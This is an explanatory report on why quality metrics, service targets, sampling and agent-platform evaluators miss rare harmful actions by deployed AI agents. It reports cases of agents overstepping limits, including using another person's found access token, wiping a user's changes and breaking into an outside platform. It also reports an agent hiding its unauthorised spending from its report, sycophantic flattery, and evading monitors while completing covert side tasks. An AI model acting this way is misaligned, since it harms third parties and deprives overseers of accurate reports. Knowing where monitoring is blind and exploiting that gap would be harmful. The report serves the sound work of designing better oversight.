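# How quality monitoring and safety monitoring of deployed AI agents conflict

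## The two kinds of monitoring and the people who do it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system. Companies that run agents do quality monitoring to check whether the service is up, fast, correct and liked by its users. They do safety monitoring to look for agent actions, however rare, that could seriously harm users, third parties or the company. Often the same people do both jobs with the same tools, and a piece of work can pass one check and fail the other.

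In February 2026, Anthropic described such a piece of work in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on tests and observed behaviour that it published with the model. During internal trials, a user asked the agent to submit a code change for review (a pull request) on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. The agent was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system and found a misplaced personal access token, which works like a password. It used the token although it had identified it as somebody else's.

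If the same events happened on a commercial service, the customer who wanted a pull request would get one and give the session a good rating. Quality monitoring would record a success. Safety monitoring should record an incident, because the agent acted with another person's credential and without anyone's permission. Both records would be accurate, but problems would start if the company kept only the success.

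*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) offers some evidence on how often a success conceals a breach of the rules. The researchers ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers under written policies and is scored on the outcome. They then had GPT-5, itself one of the models under test, check each full transcript for whether the agent obeyed the policy, stated the policy correctly, reported data faithfully, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of the scored successes contained at least one violation. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 19 in 20. Newer models have since replaced these three, and the percentages don't estimate serious harm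 because a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden transaction. The results do show that an outcome score alone cannot distinguish successes that contain violations from those that don't.

### From a session to a decision

A session is one run of an agent on one task. Its record contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, the agent's tool calls and their results and, in some systems, the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call this record the trajectory and argue that many failures are visible nowhere else. In the GitHub case, for example, the pull request itself may look ordinary, and the problem is visible only in the steps before it.

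Those steps can be hard to find. Huo and colleagues report that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 of the word fragments that models process, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. That is roughly 75,000 English words, or five hours of reading. Even a complete record does not settle whether the agent had permission. Cao and colleagues point out that conventional logs list which tools an agent called and with what parameters, but not whether the call complied with policy. In the GitHub case, the log might show a valid credential and a normal reply from the server. To recognise the incident, a reviewer also has to know who the user was, whose credential it was and what the rules allowed, and that information may be in another system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) includes fragmented logging among the complaints collected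 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology from three workshops and 87 papers.

Nobody can read every session of a large service, so a safety signal (any trace in logs, alerts or staff reports that a harmful action has happened, or that someone is attempting one) has to travel some distance before it reaches a person who can act on it:

- The company computes metrics over all sessions, such as the share that ended without an error or the average rating.
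- It takes a sample, the share of sessions that it keeps or examines in detail.
- A detector, which may be a simple rule or another AI model, goes through the sample and flags suspicious sessions.
- Some flags produce an alert, an automatic notice meant for a human to read. An alert that interrupts the person on call at once, day or night, is a page.
- The remaining alerts wait in a queue until a reviewer opens them.
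- The reviewer makes a decision: dismiss the alert, have something repaired, stop the agent, or escalate, which means passing the signal to someone with more authority or the right expertise.

Real arrangements skip stages or merge them. In its internal trials, Anthropic ran a monitor built on an earlier Claude model over roughly 10% of the new model's actions, then analysed the flagged actions with the help of another model. This found occasional incidents like the GitHub one. An action in the other 90% could be found only if somebody noticed and reported it. The following sections cover the stages in order, from the metrics to the person who can stop the agent.

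### Four differences, with an invented example

An invented example, which later sections reuse, makes the differences easier to see. An operator runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, and in 10 of them the agent takes a harmful action. The operator's staff can read 100 sessions a day. The base rate, the share of all sessions that actually contain a harmful action, is therefore 1 in 100,000, while the staff read 1 session in 10,000. The example makes the operator's task easier than it would be in practice in two ways. A real operator would not know that the number of harmful sessions was 10, since finding that out is part of the job. And reading 100 sessions a day is plausible only if most sessions are short or the staff work from summaries and excerpts; at five hours each, 100 long sessions would occupy more than 60 people.

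Quality problems are common enough for this staff to study. If 5% of sessions end in a poor answer, a random sample of 100 will contain about five, and within a few weeks the team will have a fair idea of the rate and the usual causes. The same sample will almost always contain none of the 10 harmful sessions.

An average describes one of the two kinds of event better than the other. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, gives the example of a web service that takes 100 milliseconds on average while 1% of its requests take five seconds. Counting requests in bands of response time reveals the slow ones. But in this report's invented service, the slowest 1% would be 10,000 sessions, and harmful sessions are a thousand times rarer than that. They also need not be slow, or extreme on any scale that its operator already measures.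 Averages can also hide severity. Anthropic warns that in its behavioural tests, a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could get a similar middling score for cooperation with misuse to one that always gives detailed help with sabotaging a friend's birthday party. Anthropic therefore also publishes plots that separate severity from frequency.

Users generally notice a slow or wrong answer, and some of them complain. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report on expected automated feedback requests to draw either no response or responses only from unhappy people. That bias is tolerable for finding faults in a product, but the feedback is close to useless when the customer is content and someone else is harmed, such as the owner of a borrowed credential, who may not know the session took place. The agent's own account may not help either.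 *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and left the spending out of its report, so anyone relying on that report would have had no reason to look further.

The two kinds of monitoring also differ in how much damage a single miss can do. One failed session usually leads to a retry and the loss of some goodwill. A service with a target of 99.9% success can fail 1,000 times in a million and still meet it; engineers call the permitted failures the error budget. Harmful actions have no comparable typical severity. Some do little damage, while others destroy work. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, the agent wiped out changes that a user had already made to a code repository. A few reach outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026,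 an intrusion that Schuett (2026) calls accidental in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*. A team that leaves an alert unread cannot know how serious the action behind it was.

### Reliability engineers and security analysts

Quality monitoring takes most of its methods from site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of running large software services to measured targets. Google advises teams that can measure only four things to choose latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how much demand there is), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how full the system is). SRE optimises the experience of users as a whole while interrupting engineers as little as possible. A condition justifies paging an engineer if it is "urgent, actionable, and actively or imminently user-visible", and engineers should ask whether a proposed alert definitely means that users are suffering.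 Google reasons that people can respond with real urgency only a few times a day. For the same reason, many teams set an alert budget, the number of alerts they have decided they can handle.

By that test, the GitHub case would not trigger an urgent alert, but the discipline does have room for it. Google tells engineers never to raise an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird", but exempts security auditing of narrowly defined components. Its examples of symptoms worth detecting include private content that anyone can read, which the affected users might well not notice. Its definition of an error includes not only crashes but also requests that return the wrong content under a success code or break a policy the team has set. A reliability team could therefore count a session with a borrowed credential as an error, though it would still have to build something that recognises such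 sessions.

Safety monitoring borrows more from the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates alerts. SOC analysts work through a queue, judge whether each alert is harmless or a sign of intrusion, and escalate those they cannot settle. They try to find intruders early and limit the damage. Good service figures do not reassure them much, since a capable intruder has good reason to keep the service running. They also have to consider that an intruder may be hiding its activity, a problem that an engineer dealing with a full disk does not have. Concealment may come to matter for agents too. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself as the only barrier specific to security monitoring. Anthropic found that, when testers explicitly told it to, Claude Opus 4.6 was significantly better than its predecessors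 at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The company saw no sign of systematic deception in ordinary internal use.

Neither profession developed to handle cases like the GitHub one. Rao and colleagues divide the monitoring of deployed AI into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Quality monitoring covers functionality, operations and much of human factors. Safety monitoring overlaps only loosely with security and compliance, because NIST defines security in terms of attacks and misuse. The GitHub case involved no attacker, and nothing suggests that the user meant harm. The agent overstepped while trying to finish an ordinary job. Reliability engineers could reasonably regard that as a security matter, while security analysts could reasonably regard it as a product fault.

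### Why the two jobs share tools and staff

Money is the most obvious reason for quality and safety monitoring to share records and staff. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially for long agent tasks, and that people qualified to oversee it are hard to hire. Both jobs need the same record of the session. A second copy adds storage costs and, because sessions can contain private information, gives the company another store of sensitive data to protect. Round-the-clock cover is also expensive, so a company whose engineers already take turns being on call will be tempted to send safety alerts to the same engineers.

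Sharing has advantages beyond the savings. Google notes that ordinary system monitoring also helps in analysing security breaches, since records used to diagnose a slowdown can help to reconstruct an intrusion. People using an agent for everyday work can also notice behaviour that matters for safety. Anthropic's staff produced hundreds of observations while using Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the GitHub incident is among the behaviours the company lists from that period. A small group of outside customers, who were testing mainly for capability and usability, remarked on "surprising and sometimes unwanted levels of thoroughness and resourcefulness", which is feedback about quality that also bears on safety.

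Pooled data can also expose a fault that separate teams would each dismiss. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that uses a language model to summarize hospital stays, clinic conversations and discharge instructions. Reviewers of each kind of summary occasionally flag missing information, but too rarely to seem significant. Combined, the flags form a pattern, and the cause is input above a certain length. The example depends on the three tasks sharing a weakness. Ten unrelated harmful actions in a million sessions would not form such a pattern. Kellogg and colleagues expect that very high-risk uses will still need human oversight and separate monitoring.

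A shared queue also needs a rule for what comes first. Huo and colleagues recommend ranking users' reports by frequency and business impact. That is sensible for product faults, but it would put a lone report about a borrowed credential near the bottom. They also recommend automatic alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls and regular expert review of sampled sessions, so a company that followed all of their advice would have other chances to catch the problem. Google warns that monitoring systems become complex and fragile when teams add every other way of inspecting software to them, and it prefers separate systems with simple connections between them. The two jobs could then use the same logs and still keep their own detectors, thresholds and queues.

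## Why service targets and satisfaction scores miss rare harm

People check metrics first and mostly investigate where one has moved. Reliability teams build their main metric around a service level objective (SLO), a target for the share of requests that must succeed over a period, such as 99.9% over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. Ten harmful sessions in a million barely change the measured success rate. They may not lower user ratings either, and some kinds of harm raise those ratings.

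### From a target to an alert

*Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's workbook for reliability engineers, recommends alerting on events that use up a large part of the error budget. Alerting whenever the error rate over the past ten minutes reaches 0.1% would catch every threat to the target, but ten minutes at that rate uses only 0.02% of the monthly budget. A team could receive 144 such alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its target. A 36-hour window prevents most of these unneeded alerts, but after a total outage the alert keeps firing for a day and a half. Google also advises against waiting until the error rate has stayed high for, say, an hour. A complete outage would then take as long to trigger the alert as a minor one, and one brief return to normal would restart the wait.

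The design that Google recommends uses the burn rate, which is the observed error rate divided by the error rate that the target permits. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the 30 days. At 10 it lasts three days, and in a total outage, which is a burn rate of 1,000, it lasts 43 minutes. To set a threshold, a team decides how much of the budget has to disappear, and how quickly, before someone should hear about it:

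burn rate = share of budget × length of SLO period ÷ length of window

Using 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4. As a starting point, Google suggests paging an engineer at that rate, or when 5% is used in six hours. Slower use, of 10% in one day or three days, produces a ticket for an engineer to handle the next working day. Each rule also has a short window, one twelfth as long as the main one, and fires only when the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both, so the alert stops soon after the problem does. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* describes the same scheme in a commercial monitoring product.

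A 99.9% target allows the hypothetical service, which handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, to fail 1,000 times a day, or 30,000 in 30 days. If sessions arrive evenly, the recommended thresholds work out as follows.

| Notice | Long and short window | Burn rate | Failures needed in the long window | Harmful sessions expected in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 1 hour, 5 minutes | 14.4 | 600 | 0.4 |
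| Page | 6 hours, 30 minutes | 6 | 1,500 | 2.5 |
| Ticket | 24 hours, 2 hours | 3 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Ticket | 3 days, 6 hours | 1 | 3,000 | 30 |

Even if the operator counted every harmful session as a failure, those sessions would burn the budget at a rate of 0.01. They would have to become 100 times as common to trigger the slowest alert on their own, and 1,440 times as common to trigger the fastest. Nobody could pick out the extra ten failures on a graph either, because a daily count of 900 ordinary failures varies by about 30 through chance alone. Reliability engineers would not call this a defect, since the alert exists to warn them when the target is at risk, and ten bad sessions don't threaten it.

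In practice, the count of failures would probably include fewer than ten of the harmful sessions, because software often logs them as successes. Cloudera's *Metrics Reference Glossary*, which covers a platform for running AI workflows, defines task completion strictly by the status code of the final task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that carry out vague instructions on software infrastructure, similarly rejects completion scores because an agent that force-deletes a protected branch (a separate version of a project's code that the system shields from deletion) may have "done the task".

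### Services with little traffic

On a small service, by contrast, one failure is enough to trigger a page. At 10 requests an hour, it produces an hourly error rate of 10% and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget, which allows only seven failures. The burn rate is 100, far above the threshold for a page. (Google's text gives 1,000, apparently a slip, since 10% is 100 times 0.1%.) An operator with 240 agent sessions a day would therefore get a page for a single harmful session if the software had recorded it as a failure, but would also get one for every dropped connection.

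Google suggests generating artificial traffic, combining related services into one group, changing the software so that it retries failed requests, or lowering the target. These remedies all reduce the weight of a single event, which is sensible for dropped connections but mostly wrong for harmful actions. Retrying a request does not recover a payment sent to the wrong person. Google concedes that even the complete failure of one small service may not count as significant in a combined group. Successful artificial requests can also hide the failures of real ones.

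Google mentions services that handle valuable, one-time requests that cannot be retried. Investigating every failure may make business sense there, but Google adds that the alert comes too late. Harmful agent actions are much more like these failed requests than like a slow web page.

### Satisfied users and finished tasks

Companies supplement error rates with measures of whether users got what they wanted: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, task completion and, in customer service, the share of cases closed without a human. These measures can reveal problems that an error rate misses, such as an answer that arrives quickly but is useless. Microsoft says in its product material that problems with agents often surface through user complaints, but this only works when the person harmed is a user and notices the harm.

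*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well task completion reflects what an agent did along the way. Researchers gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared the list with every change the agent made. In one task, the user asks to move a meeting. An agent that also sends unrequested invitations to outside partners oversteps, but the user would still see a meeting at the right time.

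Agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected something visible outside the organisation. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% contained an unauthorised change. That share includes the ambiguous tasks, which had no goal, so every run on them counted as a success. Without those tasks, the share is 4.1%. The researchers built traps into the tasks and did not grade severity, so neither figure can be used to estimate how often a live service causes serious harm.

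The comparison between models is more useful to an operator. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A company that chose between them by task completion would have missed the difference in unauthorised changes.

Asking was the right response to the ambiguous tasks, and the models had instructions to ask, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs. Counting cases closed without a human could make this more common. Handing a doubtful case to an employee lowers that figure even when it is the correct choice, while guessing raises it unless the customer comes back.

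Sometimes users are harmed and cannot tell. A customer who is told about a refund rule that does not exist has little reason to complain. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, all three models received perfect scores for tone in both the airline and the shop tasks, but many of their successful runs included false statements about policy or breaches of it. Customers who rated those conversations by how the agent treated them would have found nothing wrong.

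### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings do more damage when users enjoy the harmful behaviour, because the company is then praised for it. The best-documented case involves a chatbot rather than an agent. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

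OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

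The update then went through several checks. The model generally did well on offline tests, which score its answers to prepared questions, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The company judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, so good ratings were weak evidence that it had improved in any other way.

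Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not identify it as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good figures. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

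By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback was one of the signals that helped OpenAI discover the problem, but the update had changed the model's general manner, which a great many people could notice at once. A harmful action in ten sessions a day would not have attracted the same attention. In its first public statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

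OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the live comparison looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give direct feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The commitment on blocking launches matters most for safety monitoring, because it lets a warning from a few people outweigh a favourable average from many. The 2025 account doesn't show how often OpenAI has since acted on that commitment.

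### What agent platforms measure by default

Many companies will take their metrics from the platform they build their agents on. The large platforms offer separate safety metrics, but most measure what the agent wrote rather than what it did.

Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* describes more than 20 ready-made metrics. The Safety metric checks the agent's response against policies on hate speech, harassment, dangerous content, sexual material and personal data. The Task Success metric is based on observable outcomes and confirmations in the agent's own replies. In the GitHub case from the first section, an agent used somebody else's access token. A polite message from that agent saying the pull request was ready could have passed both metrics.

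Microsoft documents ten risk and safety evaluators, but only two, for prohibited actions and for leaks of sensitive data, take the agent's tool calls as input. The prohibited actions evaluator compares the agent's behaviour with a customer-approved list of forbidden actions, so it might have caught the use of the borrowed token if the customer had listed it. Both evaluators are in preview, and Microsoft does not recommend preview features for production use. The combination of evaluators it suggests for agents covers tool call accuracy, task adherence, intent resolution and content safety, but not prohibited actions.

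Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a similar selection. Its *class BuiltinEvaluator* lists 13 evaluators. Two of them, Harmfulness and Stereotyping, look for harmful content, and two others check whether the agent chose the right tool and filled in its parameters accurately. None of the 13 is specifically about permission. Amazon's announcement lists safety among "common quality dimensions", along with helpfulness and goal success.

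Alerts depend on these scores. Google Cloud's *Configure quality alerts* offers an alert template for each metric the operator has switched on, including Safety if the operator has chosen it. The published example fires when average Task Success falls below 80% over 30 minutes. The invented service handles about 21,000 sessions in that time, so more than 4,000 would have to fail outright before the alert fired. With a perfect detector of harmful actions, the same rule would fire only after more than 4,000 harmful sessions, when the expected number is 0.2. The example's settings also require the low score to persist for the full half hour, a kind of rule that Google's reliability engineers advise against. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* adds that the operator sets the percentage of traffic the monitor scores.

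Microsoft's *Monitor agents with the Agent Monitoring Dashboard* suggests an investigation when fewer than 95% of runs succeed. The invented service could fail 50,000 times a day without falling below that threshold. But the dashboard can also show results from simulated attacks, and operators can set alerts on them. Microsoft's *Monitor agent health and performance across your fleet* describes a view that groups policy, security and evaluation alerts by severity, which can keep a serious policy alert from being lost among reports of slow responses. Salesforce lets customers set alert thresholds on core metrics, such as error rate and latency, and by default waits 30 minutes between notifications. The wait reduces repeated notifications about a continuing slowdown, but if a company applied it to harmful actions, it could delay news of a second, unrelated incident.

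*Set up production monitoring*, a guide from the data and AI platform company Databricks, recommends running safety and security checks on every recorded session, but expensive quality checks on only 5% to 20%. An example in the company's older guide, *How to monitor the quality of your agent on production traffic*, lacks that distinction and sends requests with negative feedback to experts for review. A satisfied user's session, like the one in the GitHub case, would never reach the experts by that route.

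Google, Microsoft and Databricks all let customers add their own metrics. A competent team could write one to track the use of borrowed credentials, but it would have to think of that harm before seeing it on a dashboard.

### A target of zero

Reliability engineers can reasonably reply to much of this that a company could take harmful actions out of the general error budget and give them a separate target that permits none. Google already sorts requests by importance. One of its examples sets a target of 99.99% success for user logins and 99% for background tasks that users hardly notice. A stricter target for more serious failures would follow the same logic, and ten harmful sessions would no longer be hidden among 1,000 ordinary ones.

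Burn-rate alerts do not work, however, when the permitted error rate is zero, because the formula divides by that rate. They are also of little use when the rate is very low. With a target of 99.999%, a total outage uses up the monthly error budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems take their next measurement. Google concludes that engineers can meet such a target only through the design of the system. For example, if they release a change to 1% of users first, a fault that would have caused a total outage takes 43 minutes to use up the budget. The equivalent for agents would be to limit what they can access, so that they cannot find a misplaced token.

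False positives cause more trouble, because a company cannot count harmful sessions directly and has to count the sessions that a detector flags. If a detector examines all 1,000,000 daily sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, it will produce about 1,000 false breaches a day. To have an even chance of going 30 days without a false breach, it could wrongly flag at most about one harmless session in 43 million. A detector that has to judge an agent's conduct, and not just match a fixed pattern, is very unlikely to be that accurate.

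If the company counts only the cases that a reviewer has confirmed, the figure depends on how much the reviewers read. Suppose that each day the detector flags all 10 harmful sessions along with 1,000 harmless ones. Staff who read 100 of these flags at random will confirm about one harmful session. If they read no flags, the count will be zero and the company will meet its target. A manager judged on that number has a reason to prefer a narrower detector and a shorter review.

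A target of zero works better where a program can determine without judgement whether an agent broke a rule. The checker in *Task Success Is Not Enough* did this by comparing each change with a list. But the researchers had written the list for every task in advance, and they describe their boundaries as a default that others could draw differently. Customers of a live service type a request without supplying such a list. The operator can still prepare one beforehand for a narrow rule, such as that an agent may use only the credentials issued for its session. Using the GitHub token would have broken that rule immediately, and no reviewer would have had to guess whether the breach was real.

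## Which sessions are recorded and reviewed

An operator can enforce a rule about borrowed credentials only in sessions it has recorded. Large software services often keep detailed records of 1% of their traffic or less, and people read only a fraction of those. Operators usually set the sampling rate for quality monitoring, which needs only a small random sample, but a sample that small misses most rare harmful sessions.

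### Why operators sample

The practice grew out of tracing, which means recording a request as it passes through all the programs that help to answer it. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google did this. Tracing every request to a web search cluster raised the average response time by 16.3%. Tracing one request in 1,024 caused no measurable slowdown, and the first production version of Dapper used that rate for every program at Google. The team found that the missing detail rarely mattered on a busy service, because if a notable pattern appears once, "it will surface thousands of times".

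That is true even of the invented service from the first section, which runs 1,000,000 sessions a day. Ten of those are harmful, or 3,650 a year, and a sample of one in 1,024 would catch three or four of them a year. An engineer who wants to speed up a slow database query can wait months for another example, but that is too long if the agent is sending people's money to strangers.

Storage is less of an obstacle for agents than it might seem. A long session of 100,000 word fragments takes up a little under half a megabyte as text, so a million such sessions a day would fill less than half a terabyte, provided the software doesn't store the whole conversation again at every step. By comparison, Dapper was producing more than a terabyte of sampled traces a day in 2010. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends sampling for most busy services but advises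 against it for tracing language models and agents. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, from the open-source project behind widely used tracing tools, suggests considering sampling from about 1,000 traces a second and says it may be unnecessary at a few tens of small traces a second. The invented service starts about 12 sessions a second, although agent sessions are not small.

Review costs more than storage. Suppose a grading model costs $1 per million word fragments. Grading a million long sessions a day would then cost $100,000, and grading 1% of them would cost $1,000. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes the same problem on a content platform that runs hundreds of experiments at once, where a separate language model job for every variant quickly becomes infeasible. Human review is even more limited, since the invented operator's staff can read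 only 100 sessions a day. Privacy is another reason to limit both storage and review.

### Choosing at the start, at the end or by group

In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a session whether to keep it. It typically derives a number from the session's identifier and keeps the session if that number is below a cut-off. This takes little computation and is easy to set up, but the software chooses before the agent has done anything. According to OpenTelemetry, head sampling alone cannot guarantee that the operator keeps every trace with an error.

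With tail sampling, the system decides whether to keep a trace once most or all of it is available, so the decision can depend on what happened. The monitoring company SigNoz gives a typical configuration: keep every trace with an error, every trace that took longer than a second, and 5% of the rest. An operator would have to raise the one-second limit for agents, because almost every agent session takes longer than that. A harmful session that succeeds at normal speed would then have only a 5% chance of being kept. The GitHub session from the first section might have been kept by luck, because the agent was not logged in and a failed first command could have counted as an error.

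Tail sampling can also support safety monitoring directly. *Tail Sampling Processor* (pkg.go.dev, 2026), the documentation for OpenTelemetry's tail sampler, gives an example in which the sampler keeps every trace that a program has marked. An operator could use such marks to keep every session in which the agent reads a credential, makes a payment or deletes a file.

Long sessions are harder to sample, however. By default, the sampler waits 30 seconds before it decides, while an agent may work for an hour. Later events don't change the decision, but if the sampler has already cleared the session from memory, by default it treats them as a new trace and decides again, which can leave an incomplete record. If the operator raised the wait to an hour, the sampler would have to hold about 42,000 of the invented service's sessions at once, close to its default limit of 50,000. On a busy afternoon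 it could exceed that limit and drop the oldest sessions before deciding on them. Operators can also set a maximum size above which the sampler discards a trace immediately, and the longest sessions would reach it first.

Sampling by group applies different rates to different kinds of traffic. Sigelman and colleagues were replacing Dapper's fixed percentage with a target number of traces per unit of time, which automatically gives quiet services a higher sampling rate. An operator could group agents by what they can do. A 1% rate would keep only 20 records from an agent that makes payments in 2,000 sessions a day, though the operator could easily store all 2,000.

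Grouping sessions by outcome can make reviewers miss safety problems in sessions that seemed to go well. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the software that connects models to their tools, selected 20 runs with full marks and 60 without for each combination of model and software in its main sample. That makes sense for a study of errors, but if an operator sampled live sessions the same way, three quarters of the sample would come from sessions that had visibly gone wrong. Cases like the GitHub one could only appear in the remaining quarter.

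### The chance of catching a harmful session

If an operator keeps a share *s* of sessions at random, the chance that it misses one particular harmful session is 1 − *s*. The chance that it misses all of *k* harmful sessions is (1 − *s*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so:

chance of keeping at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With a 1% sample and ten harmful sessions a day, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. On about nine days out of ten, the sample contains none. The chance of missing every harmful session is (1 − *s*)^*k*, where *s* is the sampling rate and *k* is the number of harmful sessions. At a 1% rate, it takes 299 harmful sessions, or about 30 days, to bring that chance down to 5%.

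The same sample measures quality very well. If 90% of users are satisfied, a random sample of *n* sessions estimates that figure to within about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ *n*) at 95% confidence, or 0.6 percentage points for 10,000 sessions. The table compares the two uses at different sampling rates.

| Share sampled | Sessions a day | Margin on a 90% satisfaction rate | Chance that a day's sample contains a harmful session | Days for a 95% chance |
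|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5.9 points | 0.1% | 2,996 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 977 | 1.9 points | 1.0% | 307 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.6 points | 9.6% | 30 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.3 points | 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.2 points | 65% | 3 |

A quality team has little reason to review more than 1% of sessions, since reviewing ten times as many would make its estimate only 0.4 points more precise. The same increase would cut the time a safety team waits to find a problem from a month to three days.

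The top row represents the 100 sessions that the staff can read. If they choose these sessions at random, they will wait about 1,000 days on average for the first harmful one. Keeping a 1% sample and then choosing 100 of its 10,000 sessions at random does not shorten that wait, because each session still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being read. The larger sample helps only if a program or model searches it for suspicious sessions. A later section considers automated review of every session.

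### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no harm. If the true share of harmful sessions is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. Statisticians take the highest plausible rate to be the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the highest plausible rate for a clean sample of *n* sessions is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is known as the rule of three.

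If reviewers find no harmful sessions in a sample of 10,000, the upper limit on the harmful rate, at 95% confidence, is 3 in 10,000. On a service with a million sessions a day, that is up to 300 harmful sessions a day, 30 times as many as the invented service has. With a clean sample of only 100 sessions, there could be up to 30,000. To show that there are at most 10 a day, reviewers would need to check 300,000 sessions and find none harmful.

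These limits also assume that reviewers recognise every harmful session they see. If they miss half, the limit for 10,000 sessions doubles to 600 a day. (The next section deals with detector errors.)

Companies that measure banned content on social media have the same problem, even though the events they count are more common. In an example from Meta, 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views are of posts that break its rules on adult nudity and sexual activity, which is nearly 200 times the base rate of harm in the invented service. Meta says that a precise estimate takes a very large sample when people see a type of violation very rarely.

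### Harm spread over several sessions

Some harm takes more than one session. For example, an agent might copy a password into its notes in one session, use it to create an account in the next, and download customer records through that account in a third. If the operator samples each session independently at 1%, the chance of keeping all three is one in a million. Even with ten such series a day, the operator would wait about 270 years on average for one complete record. The operator has about a 3% chance of keeping at least one of the three sessions, but a reviewer who saw only the second would see an agent create an account with a valid password, which could look routine.

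Making a single decision for all three sessions raises the chance of a complete record to 1%. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* describes a way to do this. Every program involved compares the same random value with its own cut-off, which keeps their choices consistent across a trace or even a group of traces. The operator must still know which sessions belong together. Grouping them by customer account is a reasonable guess, but a permanent rule based on account numbers would always cover the same 1% of customers, so the operator would have to draw a new selection from time to time.

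### Sampling risky sessions more heavily

An operator that has some idea where harm is likely can sample more heavily there. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019), on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, explains that YouTube does this when it measures how many videos break its rules, because a uniform sample gives an unbiased estimate but usually contains too few violations for an accurate one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for content that users view. Each day it draws a random sample weighted towards content that a model scores as risky or that many people see.

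A weighted sample no longer resembles the traffic, so its plain average is wrong. To correct this, the operator counts each sampled session as the number of sessions it represents, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* calls this number the adjusted count.

Suppose the agent handles a credential or a payment in 100,000 of the invented service's daily sessions. These sessions include 8 of the 10 harmful ones, and 72% of their users are satisfied, compared with 92% in the other sessions. Overall satisfaction is therefore 90%. The operator samples 5,000 of the sessions that involve a credential or payment and 5,000 of the others.

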